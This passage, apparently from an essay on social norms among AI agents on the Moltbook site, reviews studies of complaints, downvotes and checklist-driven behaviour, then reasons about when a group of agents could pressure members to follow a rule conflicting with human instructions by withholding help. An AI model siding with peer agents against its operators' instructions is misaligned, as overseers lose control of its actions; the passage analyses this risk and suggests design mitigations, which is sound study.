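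They interpret the complaints in the right-hand column as enforcement across community boundaries, because the complaining agents objected to something that had not affected their own community, much as third-party punishers do. However, 26 of the 47 communities that the scheme entered produced no complaint. Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints, or about one for every 2,000 posts from the scheme, although many of those posts probably appeared where they were welcome. Some complaints, such as one about a feed full of code, may have concerned the agent's own reading rather than any rule.

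In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) doubt that Moltbook works as a society. They analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. A downvote is the site's closest equivalent to a fine, and only 1,084 comments received one. About 170 times as many received an upvote, whereas the researchers put downvotes at 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit. Open disagreement made up 0.01 per cent of the links between comments and posts.

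Reprimands probably seldom reached their targets either, since 91 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that the agents have no lasting memory between sessions. Even an agent that read a rebuke might therefore not have it in its input when it next posted. Leaked passwords and descriptions of attacks stayed on the site, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of working norms.

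The rules that agents did follow came from people. An OpenClaw agent with Moltbook installed fetches a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carries it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to trace six changes to these instructions. New limits on posting changed agents' behaviour at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. The instructions also told each agent to "be the friend who shows up", which may be one reason agents so rarely downvoted anything.

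It is also unclear how much of the writing was the agents' own. An agent's owner can tell it what to post, and a person could register an account with a single request sent from a script. Manik and Wang nevertheless treat their data as free of human content. Readers cannot tell from the posts whether a complaint about the token scheme came from a model's training, the owner's instructions or the owner directly.

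### When peers control something an agent needs

Agents on Moltbook lost nothing when they were reprimanded. Agents that share a task can penalize each other by withholding a result that another agent needs or by choosing a different partner. They can therefore enforce a rule without losing anything themselves, as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model.

Boyd and Richerson's first condition suggests when a group of agents could hold its members to a rule that conflicts with human instructions. Suppose an agent earns 10 points of reward for following an instruction, and each of its partners gives it help worth 3 points. If two partners refuse to help an agent that follows the instruction, it loses 6 points and still does better to follow it. If four refuse, it loses 12 and does better to obey the group. The group's power depends on how much of an agent's reward comes from its peers, and a designer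 can reduce that share by letting agents finish their work without each other's help or by assigning partners at random. One conjecture is that agents trained together could shape each other's learning by helping selectively, since each would learn to do whatever brought it help.

A language-model agent receives a refusal as more text in its input, which competes with the operator's instructions. The Moltbook evidence suggests that explicit checklist steps strongly influence such agents. But the agents there seldom had to choose between their instructions and their peers, so the evidence does not show which they would follow if the two conflicted.
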